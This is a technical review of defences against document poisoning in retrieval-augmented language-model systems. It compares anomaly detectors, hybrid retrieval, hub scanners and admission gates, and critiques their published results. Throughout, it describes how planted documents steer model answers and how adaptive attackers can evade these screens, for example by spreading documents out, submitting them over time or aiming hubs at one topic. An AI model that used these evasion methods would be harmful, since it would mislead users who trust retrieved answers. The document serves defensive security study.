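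*Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) describes a similar detector, CoordGuard, for cases where three of the top five passages are poisoned. The paper distinguishes poison that is rare in the store from poison that is rare in the retrieved set. Five passages are a negligible share of a store of 2.7 million, but they can be everything the model reads. Defences that need most retrieved passages to be clean then fail.

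### Before the question is known

GuardRAG has an advantage over an admission check because the user's question has already narrowed millions of passages to ten, half of them poisoned. A screen that runs before indexing has to look for suspicious groups among all incoming documents. Groups of similar legitimate documents are common there, such as successive versions of a policy, syndicated news stories, and product pages that differ in one number. The screen also has no question to measure relevance against, so it can't compute the first factor in GuardRAG's score.

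Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, tested what remains. They calculated each document's average similarity to its nearest neighbors in the same batch. They set the threshold on batches of real documents about one subject, so that it flagged 1% of them. The comparison is fair because bulk uploads on one subject are routine.

The test caught every attack whose documents were very close together. It caught none when the documents were somewhat more spread out, although ten such documents could still take all ten places in the results for the target question. A second test, which counted how often documents in a batch matched the same sentinel queries, helped. Against both tests and a check for hubs, the best attack took an average of 4.5 of the ten places. Pathak and Sharma also trained classifiers to tell attacks from legitimate uploads in the same region of the embedding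 space. The best caught 4.2% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. They describe this as no better than chance. It is above the 1% expected by chance, but a screen that misses so many attacks is hardly more useful.

Pathak and Sharma constructed the attack documents in these tests directly as vectors. A real attacker needs texts that are far enough apart to pass the batch test but still close enough to the question, which is probably harder. PoisonedRAG's passages closely resemble each other and would probably fail it if they arrived together.

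An attacker can submit the poisoned documents weeks apart or from different accounts, and then comparing documents within each batch finds nothing. The screen would have to compare each new document with everything the store has already admitted, and as the store grows, it will contain more legitimate documents that resemble the new one. A record of who submitted each document would help distinguish these from poisoned documents, but the embeddings don't contain that information.

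The signal disappears when there is only one poisoned document. GuardRAG never removes a cluster of fewer than three passages, and according to its paper, the pattern may be too weak when the system retrieves only a few poisoned passages. Several attacks published in 2026 use only one document. Pathak and Sharma found that for 50.6% of 10,200 test questions, one document with the same embedding as the question would pass their check for hubs and become the top result.

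One false document may be enough to change the answer, depending on what the system retrieves with it. Zou and colleagues found that the attack's success rate rose with the number of poisoned passages among the five results and became very high once they were the majority. If operators store several accurate passages on the most important questions, an attacker will probably need several false ones to outweigh them, and a group is easier to detect than a single document.

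## Why the same filter gives different results on different collections

A widely repeated claim is that embedding anomaly detection cuts the success rate of poisoning from 95% to 20%. Wanda opens *How to Secure RAG APIs* with both figures as though they applied to RAG systems in general. They come from a single exercise that Amine Raji ran in 2026, using a store that contained five honest documents. He discussed it on Hacker News, as aminerj, in *Document poisoning in RAG systems*.

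### Three false documents among eight

One of the five documents gave a financial figure of $24.7 million. Raji added three false documents that put it at $8.3 million and presented this as an official correction, with phrases such as "CFO-approved correction". He kept all eight in ChromaDB, a common vector store, and used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write the answers. The model gave the false figure 95% of the time, even when its context also contained the true one.

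Raji tested five defences, first separately and then together.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Sanitising text on ingestion | 95% |
| Hardening the prompt | 85% |
| Embedding anomaly detection | 20% |
| All five together | 10% |

The other two defences, access controls and output monitoring, both did far worse than anomaly detection, according to daily.dev's summary of his article. Sanitising presumably failed because the false documents were plain business prose with nothing to strip out.

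The detector takes about 50 lines of code and seems to apply two tests. The first compares each new passage with those already in the store and apparently treats closeness as suspicious, whereas an ordinary outlier score flags distance. That makes some sense, since a false correction has to be about the same subject as the document it contradicts. The second checks whether passages that arrive together are unusually close to each other, as three versions of the same false correction would be.

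In the discussion, Raji gives no thresholds, false-positive rate or number of trials. All his success rates are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 runs per defence, although he may have rounded them. With 20 runs, there would be four successes with anomaly detection alone and two with all five defences together.

The 20% is the share of runs in which the model gave the false answer. It depends on the model as well as the detector, so it is not the detector's miss rate. If every run put the same three documents through the same detector, the detector would have made the same decisions each time, and the variation between runs would have come from the model.

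### Why the figures don't carry over

Raji warns that a five-document store is the attacker's best case, and that an attacker would need proportionally more poisoned documents in a mature collection. The warning is fair, but "proportionally" overstates it, because PoisonedRAG needed only five passages per question among 2.7 million. The difficulty of the attack depends on how many legitimate passages compete for the same question, as with the patient records in the MINJA tests.

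Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* studies AI agents that search the web and find planted pages. In controlled tests, about 80% of queries returned the attacker's answer, compared with nearly 25% when the planted pages competed with more than 100,000 clean documents. These figures can't correct Raji's 95% because the attack was different, but they suggest that a rate measured in a very small collection is probably too high for a large one.

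The detector has a different problem in a large store, because honest documents have more near neighbours there. Suppose an honest new passage has probability p of being suspiciously close to any one stored passage. If these chances are independent, the probability that it is too close to at least one of n stored passages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an honest passage has a one in 1,000 chance of overlapping with any given stored passage enough to be flagged, and these overlaps are independent, the detector would flag 0.5% of honest passages in a store of five, 63% in a store of 1,000 and more than 99% in a store of 5,000. Real overlaps come in groups, so the rate would rise less steeply. The operator can reduce false alarms by tightening the threshold, but a false correction would then need to differ only slightly more from the original to get through.

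A reader raised much the same objection with Raji, citing a collection of interviews with Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, who makes the same point about Linux's name in many of them. The reader also worried that comparing each new passage with every stored one would become too slow. Speed is less of a problem because vector indexes already avoid exhaustive comparisons.

Another reader runs a system on classical Buddhist texts, which exist in several independent editions. A false version of a well-known passage uses mostly the same words on the same subject, so its embedding should be close to those of the genuine editions. It therefore seems unlikely that a poisoned document contradicting them would stand out among the embeddings almost at once, as Raji suggested.

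### One document and three centroids

Scores based on distance from the centroid also depend on the collection. Suppose embeddings have three dimensions, for security, travel and cookery. Clean documents on each subject are spread evenly around that subject's axis, within 18° of it. Someone uploads a false notice about logging in to a travel-booking site, and its embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0).

In a store that contains only security documents, the centroid points along (1, 0, 0). The notice's cosine with it is 0.8, so its score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.20. In a store with equal numbers of documents on all three subjects, the centroid points along (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), and the score is

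1 − (0.8 × 0.58 + 0.6 × 0.58 + 0 × 0.58) ≈ 0.19

| Collection | Scores of clean documents | Score of the notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security only | 0 to 0.05 | 0.20 | Flagged |
| Cookery only | 0 to 0.05 | 1.00 | Flagged |
| Equal parts security, travel and cookery | 0.20 to 0.70 | 0.19 | Passes |

The notice has almost the same score in the first and third stores, but it is four times as far from the centre as any clean document in one and closer to the centre than every clean document in the other. Any threshold that caught the notice in the mixed store would also flag everything else. An operator who copied a threshold of 0.1 from the security store to the mixed one would quarantine the whole collection.

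A single-topic store is not safe either. A false notice purely about security, at (1, 0, 0), would score 0 in the security store.

### Security vocabulary in two collections

In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton compared about 68,000 questions and answers from Security Stack Exchange, a computer security forum, with about 97,000 Wikipedia articles from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Thornton embedded both collections with the same OpenAI encoder and ranked passages by cosine similarity.

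The attack uses two documents. The first, which Thornton calls a sleeper, is mostly ordinary advice on a subject such as access control, with phrases that bring its embedding close to that of the second, the trigger. The trigger begins with similar advice and ends with harmful instructions. Thornton counted an attack as successful only if both documents appeared in the results for the target question and the attack was stealthy, meaning they appeared for fewer than 30% of harmless questions.

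| Nine attacks per collection, top ten results | Security | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Both documents retrieved for the target question | 4 | 9 |
| Stealthy | 6 | 0 |
| Both conditions met | 1 | 0 |

A larger test of 25 attacks on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles showed the same pattern. The search returned both documents for the target question every time, but it also returned them for 92 to 100% of the harmless questions on average.

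The Wikipedia collection, which Thornton describes as a defence in itself, protects only against an attacker who needs to stay hidden. For one who doesn't, Wikipedia was the easier target, because the harmful document reached the top results in every attack. Thornton argues that security terms are so unusual in an encyclopedia that any question with a related word brings up the planted documents. A simpler explanation may be that an encyclopedia has few passages about restoring access to a company's login system, so the planted ones have little competition, as in Raji's store.

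A third collection contained 156,777 documents from a network security vendor. Documents optimised for other collections failed in all three scenarios, while documents optimised for this one ranked first or second in all three. Thornton takes this as initial evidence that attacks depend on the collection. But the vendor's collection also used a different encoder, and optimised text often fails to transfer between encoders, so the test can't separate the effect of the collection from that of the encoder.

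The effect of vocabulary is clearest in Thornton's keyword score, which averages the rarity of a document's words. The usual measure of a word's rarity is its inverse document frequency:

idf(w) = log(N / n_w)

where N is the number of documents and n_w the number that contain the word w. Suppose two collections each have 100,000 documents, and words such as "bypass" and "injection" each occur in 100 encyclopedia articles but in 10,000 security posts. Their rarity is log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 in the encyclopedia and log 10 ≈ 2.3 on the forum.

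Suppose a tenth of the words in a poisoned document are of this kind, and the rest average 1.5 in either collection. The document then averages 2.04 in the encyclopedia and 1.58 on the forum. If clean documents in both average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the poisoned one is 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in the encyclopedia but only 0.4 above it on the forum. The score isn't specific to attacks, though, so a harmless article full of the Latin names of beetles could score higher than the poisoned document.

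### Thornton's detection results

Besides centroid distance and word rarity, Thornton describes three detectors that use records of which questions return which documents. One looks for pairs of documents that keep appearing together. Another, the query pattern differential (QPD), compares how often a document is returned for sensitive and for benign questions:

QPD(d) = f_sensitive(d) / (f_sensitive(d) + f_benign(d))

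A document returned only for sensitive questions scores 1. The last detector looks for a sudden rise in how often the store returns a document. Thornton did not test this detector because it needs logs from a system in long-term use.

The results for the other four are F1 scores. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where R is recall and P is precision, the share of flagged documents that are poisoned. It reaches 1 only when a screen catches every poisoned document and flags nothing else.

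| Detector | F1, Wikipedia | F1, security |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centroid | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Word rarity | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| QPD | 0.632 | 0.171 |
| Documents retrieved together | 0.182 | 0.003 |

Every detector did better on Wikipedia. Thornton reports a 3.7-fold gap for QPD and gaps of 13-fold to 62-fold for the other detectors, and labels the detection results exploratory.

The label is appropriate because the figures for word rarity conflict. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that detector caught 66.7% of poisoned documents in the security collection and 100% on Wikipedia, a 1.5-fold gap rather than a 40-fold one. The recall figures in the paper are all multiples of one-sixth, so there may have been only six poisoned documents per collection. If so, catching four with about 68 false alarms would give an F1 of roughly 0.10, ten times the best score in the table. Either one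 of the figures is wrong or they come from different tests.

QPD's result on Wikipedia is also puzzling. In the first test, the planted documents there appeared for 50 to 70% of harmless questions. A document returned for every sensitive question and 60% of harmless ones would have a QPD of about 0.63, well below the score near 1 that Thornton describes as the sign of an attack. Perhaps the search returned few clean articles for sensitive questions, in which case the detector was mainly finding the documents about security.

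Filtering by word rarity plausibly works less well on a security forum, given how the score is calculated. Thornton advises against assuming that a defence tested on general knowledge will work on technical documents.

### Adding keyword search

Thornton's main recommendation is to change how the store ranks passages. Hybrid retrieval combines vector similarity with BM25, the keyword method that never returned the optimised passages of Zhong and colleagues:

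score(q, d) = α v(q, d) + (1 − α) b(q, d)

Suppose a retriever ranks passages by 0.7 times their vector similarity plus 0.3 times their BM25 keyword score, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each question. A poisoned passage with the highest vector similarity, 1.0, but a keyword score of 0.1 gets 0.73. A legitimate passage with a vector similarity of 0.85 and a keyword score of 0.6 gets about 0.78 and ranks above it.

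In a test of 50 attacks on the full security collection, vector search put both planted documents, the sleeper and the trigger, in the top five for 19 attacks (38%). Hybrid search did so for none, at α values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. But the trigger contains the harmful instructions and may well be enough by itself, and Thornton never gave a model the trigger without the sleeper. Vector search put at least one of the two documents in the top five for 36 of the 50 attacks. Thornton gives no equivalent figure for hybrid search.

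Thornton then optimised 25 attacks for vector similarity and keywords together. The table compares them with the original attacks.

| Optimised for | Search | Both documents retrieved | Both retrieved and stealthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | Vector only | 38% | 6% |
| Vectors | Hybrid, all three values of α | 0% | 0% |
| Vectors and keywords | Hybrid, α = 0.7 | 100% | 20% |
| Vectors and keywords | Hybrid, α = 0.5 | 100% | 36% |
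| Vectors and keywords | Hybrid, α = 0.3 | 100% | 44% |

Thornton compares 38% for vector search with 20 to 44% for hybrid search, but these figures use different measures. The 38% counts attacks that retrieved both documents, while the hybrid figures also require stealth. On either measure, the adaptive attack on hybrid search succeeded more often than the original attack on vector search, although Thornton concludes that hybrid search makes attacks significantly harder even against this adaptive attacker.

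Thornton tested the adaptive attacks on a sample of only 2,000 documents, which makes planted documents easier to retrieve, and did not try them against vector search alone. The results therefore don't show that hybrid search makes a store less safe. Attacks that only added keywords to the planted documents failed in all 25 configurations tested.

An attacker may not need to optimise anything. The simpler version of PoisonedRAG starts each passage with a copy of the target question, which raises the passage's keyword search score. Hybrid search therefore defends better against passages that match a question only in the embedding space than against false documents that use the question's own words.

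Thornton recommends setting α to 0.5 or lower, which gives keywords at least half the weight. But 0.7 looks better in the results, because it blocked the original attacks just as completely and allowed the fewest adaptive ones. Thornton did not measure how these settings affect the quality of ordinary search results, so an operator would have to test that before choosing one.

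## Scanning an index for documents that are retrieved too often

Thornton's best detector used records of which questions return a document. A simpler method counts how many questions return the document, whatever their subject. A high count can reveal a poisoned document near the centre of a collection, where its outlier score would look normal. However, some harmless documents have high counts too.

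### Hubs without an attacker

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, studied how hubs arise in ordinary data. For each point x in a collection, they counted N_k(x), the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Every point has exactly k nearest neighbours, so the average count is always k. To measure how unevenly the counts are distributed, they used skewness:

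S = E[(N_k − μ)³] / σ³

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts. Skewness is near 0 when the counts lie evenly around the mean and large when a few points have far higher counts than the rest. The table gives the skewness for 10,000 random points with k = 5, using straight-line distance.

| Dimensions | Uniform random data | Normal random data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
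| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 |

*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) explains the link with dimension. In high-dimensional data, distances tend to be nearly equal, so a point only slightly closer to the mean than the others can be the nearest neighbour of many of them.

Suppose 10,000 points have coordinates that each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In three dimensions, a typical point is about 0.1 from its nearest neighbour and about 1.6 from the centre, so a document at the centre would be the nearest neighbour of only a few others. In 1,000 dimensions, two random points are about 44.7 apart, with a standard deviation of only about 1, and a typical point is about 41 from its nearest neighbour. The centre is only about 31.6 from a typical point, so a document there would be the nearest neighbour of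 practically every other one. Real documents rarely lie at the exact centre, but those slightly closer to it than most also tend to be the nearest neighbours of more documents, to a lesser degree.

Radovanović and colleagues also examined 50 real data sets and found a rank correlation of 0.62 between dimension and skewness. The effect was weaker than in random data, because real data usually vary along far fewer directions than they have coordinates. One data set has 617 coordinates but varies along only about 14 directions, and its skewness was 1.1 (with k = 10).

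One exception in their experiments was normally distributed data centred on zero, which produced no marked hubs under cosine similarity, presumably because no direction is then closer to the data than any other. Text embeddings lack this protection because most encoders place them in a fairly narrow range of directions.

### One image for 21,000 captions

*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) turned this property into an attack on image and audio search. In the main test, people search 5,000 photographs by typing a caption. An encoder called ImageBind, which embeds images and text in the same space, finds the closest photograph. The researchers averaged the embeddings of 100 random captions, then slightly altered an arbitrary photograph to move its embedding towards that average.

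The altered photograph came first for 21,136 of 25,000 captions, while the strongest natural hub came first for 102. The share of captions for which the correct photograph came first fell from 48.4% to 10.9%, but the share for which it was in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%. A single hub can take only one place in each set of results, so it does the most damage in a system that uses just the top result.

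The attack worked so well because captions were, on average, more similar to the altered photograph than to the photographs they described. The average cosine similarity was 0.392 between a caption and the altered photograph, but only 0.311 between a caption and its own photograph. The latter is low because ImageBind's text and image embeddings lie some way apart.

Text stores have no such gap, so these figures probably exaggerate the threat to them. When Zhang and colleagues used photographs as both queries and gallery, the planted hub's lead over the strongest natural hub shrank from 207-fold to 1.9-fold on the most resistant encoder. They did not test text documents. The closest comparison is GASLITE, which needed 100 passages to reach the top ten results for 0.5 to 18.6% of questions on any subject when the encoder used cosine similarity.

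An attacker can also make a hub for one subject. Zhang and colleagues aimed some photographs at captions containing a chosen word, and others at one of 1,000 clusters of similar captions. They then tested query-bank normalisation, an existing remedy for natural hubs. It keeps a bank of typical queries and lowers the score of any item that ranks highly for too many of them.

| Hub aimed at | Came first for its targets | With normalisation |
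|---|---|---|
| All captions | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| Captions containing one word | 28.6% | 22.9% |
| Captions in one cluster | 100.0% | 95.3% |

Normalisation stopped the general hub from ranking first but did little against the specific ones, because few queries in the bank concern their subject. The test also assumed that the operator updates the calculation after every upload, which takes a lot of computation in a large store. With periodic updates, a new hub keeps its full score until the next update.

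### How Cisco's detector works

In February 2026 Cisco released Adversarial Hubness Detector, an open-source program that scans an existing index for hubs. It works with several common vector stores, including Pinecone and FAISS. Chang, Habler and Narajala, who announced it, recommend checking any document it flags for malicious content. The scan has six steps:

1. The program assembles a sample of queries. Cisco's tests used 10,000, half of them random documents from the collection and half the centres of clusters.
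2. It runs each query and makes a weighted count of how often each document appears in the top k results. Cisco set k to 20.
3. It converts the counts to robust z-scores, using the median and the median absolute deviation.
4. It measures how widely each document's appearances, or hits, are spread across topics.
5. It adds random noise to the queries and checks whether the leading candidates keep their hits.
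6. It looks for duplicates, then combines the results into one score.

Ignoring the weights, 10,000 queries with 20 results each produce 200,000 results in total. In a collection of 5,000 documents, the average document therefore appears 40 times. A hub returned for half the queries appears 5,000 times.

None of the sampled queries is a real question. Questions and reference passages can have quite different embeddings, as in the medical study, so a document that is retrieved for many real questions might be retrieved for fewer of the sampled queries. Cisco acknowledges that accuracy depends on a representative sample, and an operator with a log of real questions would do better to use those instead.

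### Spread across topics

The fourth step uses normalised entropy. If p_j is the share of a document's hits that come from queries on topic j, and there are m topics, the score is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_m log p_m) / log m

Topics with no hits add nothing. The score is 0 if all the hits come from one topic and 1 if every topic supplies the same number. Suppose a company's store covers five topics, and two documents have 40 hits each:

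| Document | Travel | Pay | Security | Building | Legal | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel price limits | 38 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| A planted hub | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0.99 |

For the hotel document, the shares are 0.95, 0.025 and 0.025. The sum is 0.233, and dividing by log 5 = 1.609 gives 0.14. The two documents have the same number of hits, so the count alone does not distinguish them.

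Entropy is not much use alone, because it ignores the number of hits. A document that appears only five times, once for each topic, gets the maximum score of 1. A staff handbook or a glossary may also score highly for legitimate reasons.

Cisco measured a spread of 0.92 for hubs aimed at every subject and 0.06 for hubs aimed at a single subject. A single-subject hub therefore looks even more specialised than the hotel document, so this step can't help find it.

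### Stability under noise, and duplicates

The stability score is a document's average number of hits with noisy queries divided by its number of hits with the original queries. A document near the centre of the queries should keep most of its hits when the queries move a little, so Cisco treats a score near 1 as a sign of a hub.

However, Cisco treats low stability as suspicious too. It tested a second kind of planted item, made by averaging the embeddings of varied documents. Noise changed the hits of these items by up to 68%, compared with less than 4% for hubs made using the method of Zhang and colleagues. Only a middling score is therefore reassuring, but the test compared only the two kinds of planted item, so it doesn't show where ordinary documents fall.

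The noise was also 15 times stronger than the program's default, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for each number in the embedding instead of 0.01. For a unit-length embedding of 512 numbers, noise this strong has a length of about 3.4, and the altered query has a cosine similarity of only 0.28 with the original, compared with about 0.98 at the default setting. The 68% is therefore weak evidence of how the program behaves at its default settings.

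Cisco's duplicate check groups exact copies and passages with nearly identical embeddings, then lowers the scores of large groups on the reasoning that they are often templates. GuardRAG instead removes tight groups of retrieved passages because they may be poisoned. An attacker who planted enough near-copies might therefore benefit from Cisco's rule.

### Results with a fixed review budget

Cisco ranked the items by score and assumed that a reviewer would open a fixed share of them, starting from the top. In a collection of 5,000, a share of 0.2% is ten items. The planted hubs were aimed at varied queries.

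| Collection of about 5,000 items | Planted hubs | Items reviewed | Hubs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 (photographs) | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Food-101 (photographs) | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| MS COCO (photographs) | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| MS COCO (photographs) | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| FiQA (financial text) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The results are good, but only five of the 25 hubs were in a text collection. Cisco also planted the hubs directly as vectors. A real attacker needs a text whose embedding is close to the chosen vector, and such texts usually make weaker hubs.

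The budgets also made the test easier, because they equalled the number of planted hubs or twice that number, and an operator doesn't know how many hubs there are. A budget of ten would send the reviewer ten harmless documents if the store were clean, and at most a tenth of the hubs if it contained 100. Cisco's statement that a 0.1% budget caught every hub can't be true of the photographs, because that budget covers about five items and there were ten hubs.

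Cisco also measured how much the steps contribute on Food-101. With ten items reviewed, the count alone found eight hubs, and adding the spread across topics found all ten. The full program found nine, so the remaining checks seem to have pushed one hub down the list. A one-hub difference doesn't prove much, but these tests give no evidence that the extra checks improved the ranking of general hubs.

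### Why topic-specific hubs disappeared from the list

In another test, Cisco planted ten hostile hubs that each targeted one subject, along with 15 harmless hubs that appeared for queries on every subject. A scan of the whole collection with a budget of ten found none of the hostile hubs, even though the AUROC was 0.995.

The two figures are compatible. An AUROC of 0.995 means that, on average, 0.5% of the harmless items ranked above a hostile hub, or about 25 in a collection of 5,000. A reviewer who stops after ten items would not reach a hub at that position, because the harmless hubs alone were enough to fill the list.

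Suppose that in a collection of 5,000 harmless documents, 15 rank above all ten poisoned ones and the rest rank below. The AUROC is then 0.997, and recall depends entirely on the budget:

| Documents reviewed | Poisoned documents found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 5 | 50% |
| 25 | 10 | 100% |

A low enough score threshold would avoid this problem because it doesn't limit how many documents are flagged, but it would make the reviewer's workload unpredictable. An operator who keeps a fixed budget could record harmless hubs after the first review and leave them out of later lists unless those documents have changed.

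Cisco's solution is to scan by topic. The program uses only queries on one topic, so a document retrieved for every topic loses its advantage over one retrieved for only that topic. When Cisco scanned the targeted topic this way, recall rose from 0% to 100%.

An operator usually would not know which subject to scan. Food-101 has 101 categories, so reviewing ten items for each would mean up to 1,010 reviews in a collection of about 5,000, though some items would appear on several lists. Topic scans are most practical for a few sensitive subjects, such as payments or drug doses. Their benefit is uncertain even for those subjects, because Pathak and Sharma later found that topic-level tests added nothing on text collections where a global count had already caught every effective hub.

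### When poison makes up more of the collection

Cisco also raised the share of planted hubs from 2% or less to 30% and measured the AUROC of the hub count.

| Planted share | MS COCO | Food-101 | FiQA | PubMed (medical abstracts) | CodeSearchNet (program code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or less | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
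| 20% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Detection remained effective on the photographs but fell sharply on the three collections of text and code, which are closer to what a typical assistant searches. At 30% poison, the score on code was not much better than guessing.

Cisco's explanation is that the planted hubs shift the baseline against which the program measures each document. This would lower the z-scores, but it can't lower the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Subtracting a different median from every count and dividing by a different spread doesn't change that order.

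A more likely cause is that the hubs compete for a fixed number of places in the results. If hubs make up a share f of the collection and fill every place, their average count is 1/f times the collection's average. That limits them to 50 times the average when they are 2% of the collection, and to 3.3 times when they are 30%. Some hubs will take far more than their share, leaving others to appear no more often than a clean document.

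Cisco considers it unlikely that 10 to 30% of the documents in a store would be poisoned, and suggests that simpler checks, such as alarms on the rate of new documents, would catch an attack of that size. That is reasonable for a store of a million documents, where 10% would be 100,000 uploads. It is less reassuring for a new or small store, such as the one in Raji's exercise, where three of the eight documents were poisoned.

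### From 5,000 items to a million

To estimate false alarms, Cisco scanned a million web passages from MS MARCO without planting any hubs. All of them scored below 10, with 99% scoring no more than 2.3 and 99.9% no more than 5.0. Planted hubs had scored between 13 and 17 in the earlier tests, and Cisco recommends investigating anything above 10.

Cisco describes this as a 5.8-fold separation between clean and planted items. That figure compares the hubs with the 99th percentile of the clean scores, but the 1% of clean passages above that percentile, or 10,000 in every million, are the ones that would cause false alarms. The lowest-scoring hubs scored only about 1.3 times the recommended threshold of 10, which no clean passage reached.

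The hubs and the clean passages also came from different collections, whose scores may not be comparable. If Cisco again used 10,000 queries and 20 results per query, there were only 200,000 result slots for a million passages. At least 800,000 passages would never have appeared, so the median count and the median absolute deviation would both be zero, and the z-score would depend on the minimum value the program uses for the denominator. With the same settings, the average count in a collection of 5,000 passages is 40. A hub planted among the million passages might have stood out just as clearly, but this test can't show that.

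Three Cisco employees wrote the announcement, and Cisco uses the research in AI Defense, a commercial product. The code is open, so other people can check the claims. Pathak and Sharma ran the detector on 100,000 text documents, and it caught every planted hub, with an AUROC of 1.0, although these hubs were also vectors. Natural hubs still cause false alarms. Pathak and Sharma's own screen, which also counts how many queries would return a document, flagged 86% of the natural hubs in that collection.

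### Staying below the count

In Cisco's tests, the attacker did not know about the detector and tried to reach as many queries as possible. An attacker who knew about it could target fewer. In a collection of 5,000, a document that appears for 1% of the 10,000 sampled queries has 100 hits, or 2.5 times the average. Natural hubs can exceed the average by much more, and the strongest one in the MS COCO gallery was the top result for about 20 times as many captions as the average photograph.

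Many attackers don't need a hub. Chang and colleagues cite the Copilot demonstration and GeminiJack as real-world examples of the threat, but neither needed a document that unrelated questions would retrieve. Jane's file had to match only one question, and the GeminiJack document only searches on one subject. Counting how often each document is retrieved also misses groups. Pathak and Sharma showed that ten documents with ordinary counts can together fill the top ten results for a chosen question.

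## Testing each document before it is admitted

Cisco's scanner finds hubs only after they have entered the index, when users may already have received answers based on them. Pathak and Sharma run a similar count on each new document before the store can return it. Their admission gate, which they described in June 2026, is the most direct test so far of screening before indexing. It caught nearly all the hubs they planted, but also quarantined most of the clean documents that queries return most often.

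### How the gate scores a document

The defender keeps M sentinel queries. For each sentinel q_j, the gate stores a number τ_j, the similarity between the sentinel and the document now in k-th place in its results. A new document d would enter those results if its own similarity to the sentinel is higher than τ_j. The document's score is the share of sentinels whose results it would enter:

h(d) = (number of sentinels with e_d · q_j > τ_j) / M

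Here e_d is the document's embedding, scaled to length 1. If the score reaches a threshold θ, the gate quarantines the document for review. Otherwise the document goes into the index.

Suppose one sentinel is the question "How much may a hotel cost?", and its tenth-closest passage in the store has a similarity of 0.71. A new page on travel expenses with a similarity of 0.78 would enter the top ten, which counts as one hit. The page might score a hit or two on other travel questions, but none on questions about pay or parking. A hub would score hits on all three subjects.

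Pathak and Sharma used 5,571 sentinels, each with a top-ten list, and chose a threshold of 0.0007 so that the gate would flag 1% of clean documents. At that threshold, the gate quarantines a document that appears in about four lists (5,571 × 0.0007 ≈ 3.9). This is well above the average for their 100,000 documents, which share 55,710 places, or about 0.56 each. In a store of 5,000 documents, the same sentinels would give an average of about 11, and a limit of four would flag a large part of the store. An operator therefore has to set the threshold for each store and adjust it as the store grows.

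A new document can push another one out of a sentinel's results, which raises the threshold τ_j. The gate keeps the 50 highest similarities for each sentinel, so it can usually update τ_j after an addition or a deletion without searching the store again. An addition took about 0.72 milliseconds whether the store held 10,000 or 80,000 documents, while recalculating every threshold took between 0.56 and 4.2 seconds.

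The gate adds only 3.1% to ingestion time, largely because encoding a document takes much longer than scoring it. When eight threads scored and inserted documents that already had embeddings, throughput was 29% lower than with insertion alone. With a fast encoder, the overhead would probably be well above 3%.

### Hubs as vectors and as text

The store combined four public collections, mostly on finance and COVID-19 research. Pathak and Sharma split the collections' 10,200 queries in half. One half and the centres of 500 clusters served as sentinels. The simulated attacker built hubs from the other half, so the gate had to catch hubs aimed at questions that were not among its sentinels. Because both halves came from the same collections, the sentinels resembled the attacker's questions more closely than they might in practice.

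| Planted hubs | Encoder | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects, built as vectors | BGE-large | 100% |
| One topic, built as vectors | BGE-large | 100% |
| One topic, realised as text, average of five runs | BGE-large | 91% |
| One topic, realised as text, worst run | BGE-large | 79% |
| One topic, built as vectors | E5-large | 58% |

The text hubs are the more realistic test. They were meaningless 32-token strings whose embeddings were close to the intended vectors (average cosine 0.86). A hub that is off its intended position appears in fewer lists, which probably explains why some were missed. A fluency filter would catch most such strings, so using both checks might have caught more than 91%.

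The topic-specific results also depend on how strongly the attack avoids other topics. Pathak and Sharma varied this with a penalty on hits on other topics, which they set to 2 in advance for the main comparison. The table gives the results for vectors on BGE-large.

| Penalty | Average sentinel lists entered | Share of the topic's queries reached | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,175 | 93% | 100% |
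| 2 | about 368 | 59% | 100% |
| 4 | about 61 | 25% | 92.5% |
| 8 | fewer than 3 | 7% | 35.5% |
| 16 | fewer than 3 | 0% | 0% |

An attacker can therefore evade the gate, but only with a hub that misses most of the topic's queries. Pathak and Sharma count a hub as effective if it reaches at least 20% of those queries, and the gate caught at least 92.5% of effective hubs on average at every setting. An attacker who cares about a few particular questions might accept a hub that reaches only 7% of the queries, and the gate missed nearly two-thirds of the hubs at that level.

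### Why popular documents end up in quarantine

Pathak and Sharma kept the threshold fixed and measured false positives on several groups of clean documents.

| Clean documents | Number tested | Quarantined |
|---|---|---|
| Overview and definition passages | 1,500 | 1.1% |
| Random documents from the store | 2,000 | 1.2% |
| Simple English Wikipedia passages | 1,500 | 0.0% |
| Natural hubs | 1,000 | 86.2% |

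The overview passages were included to test whether the gate would flag documents merely for being general, and it did not. The natural hubs were the 1% of documents that queries returned most often. In a second store of 100,000 general web and encyclopedia documents, the gate flagged 93.6% of the natural hubs.

The low and high rates come largely from the same false alarms. A threshold that flags 1% of clean documents by their counts will mostly select the 1% with the highest counts, which are nearly by definition natural hubs. At a rate of 1.2%, the gate would flag about 1,200 of the 100,000 documents, and 862 of those, about seven in ten, would be natural hubs. An operator who looked only at the overall false-positive rate would not notice that the false alarms fall mainly on the documents users rely on most.

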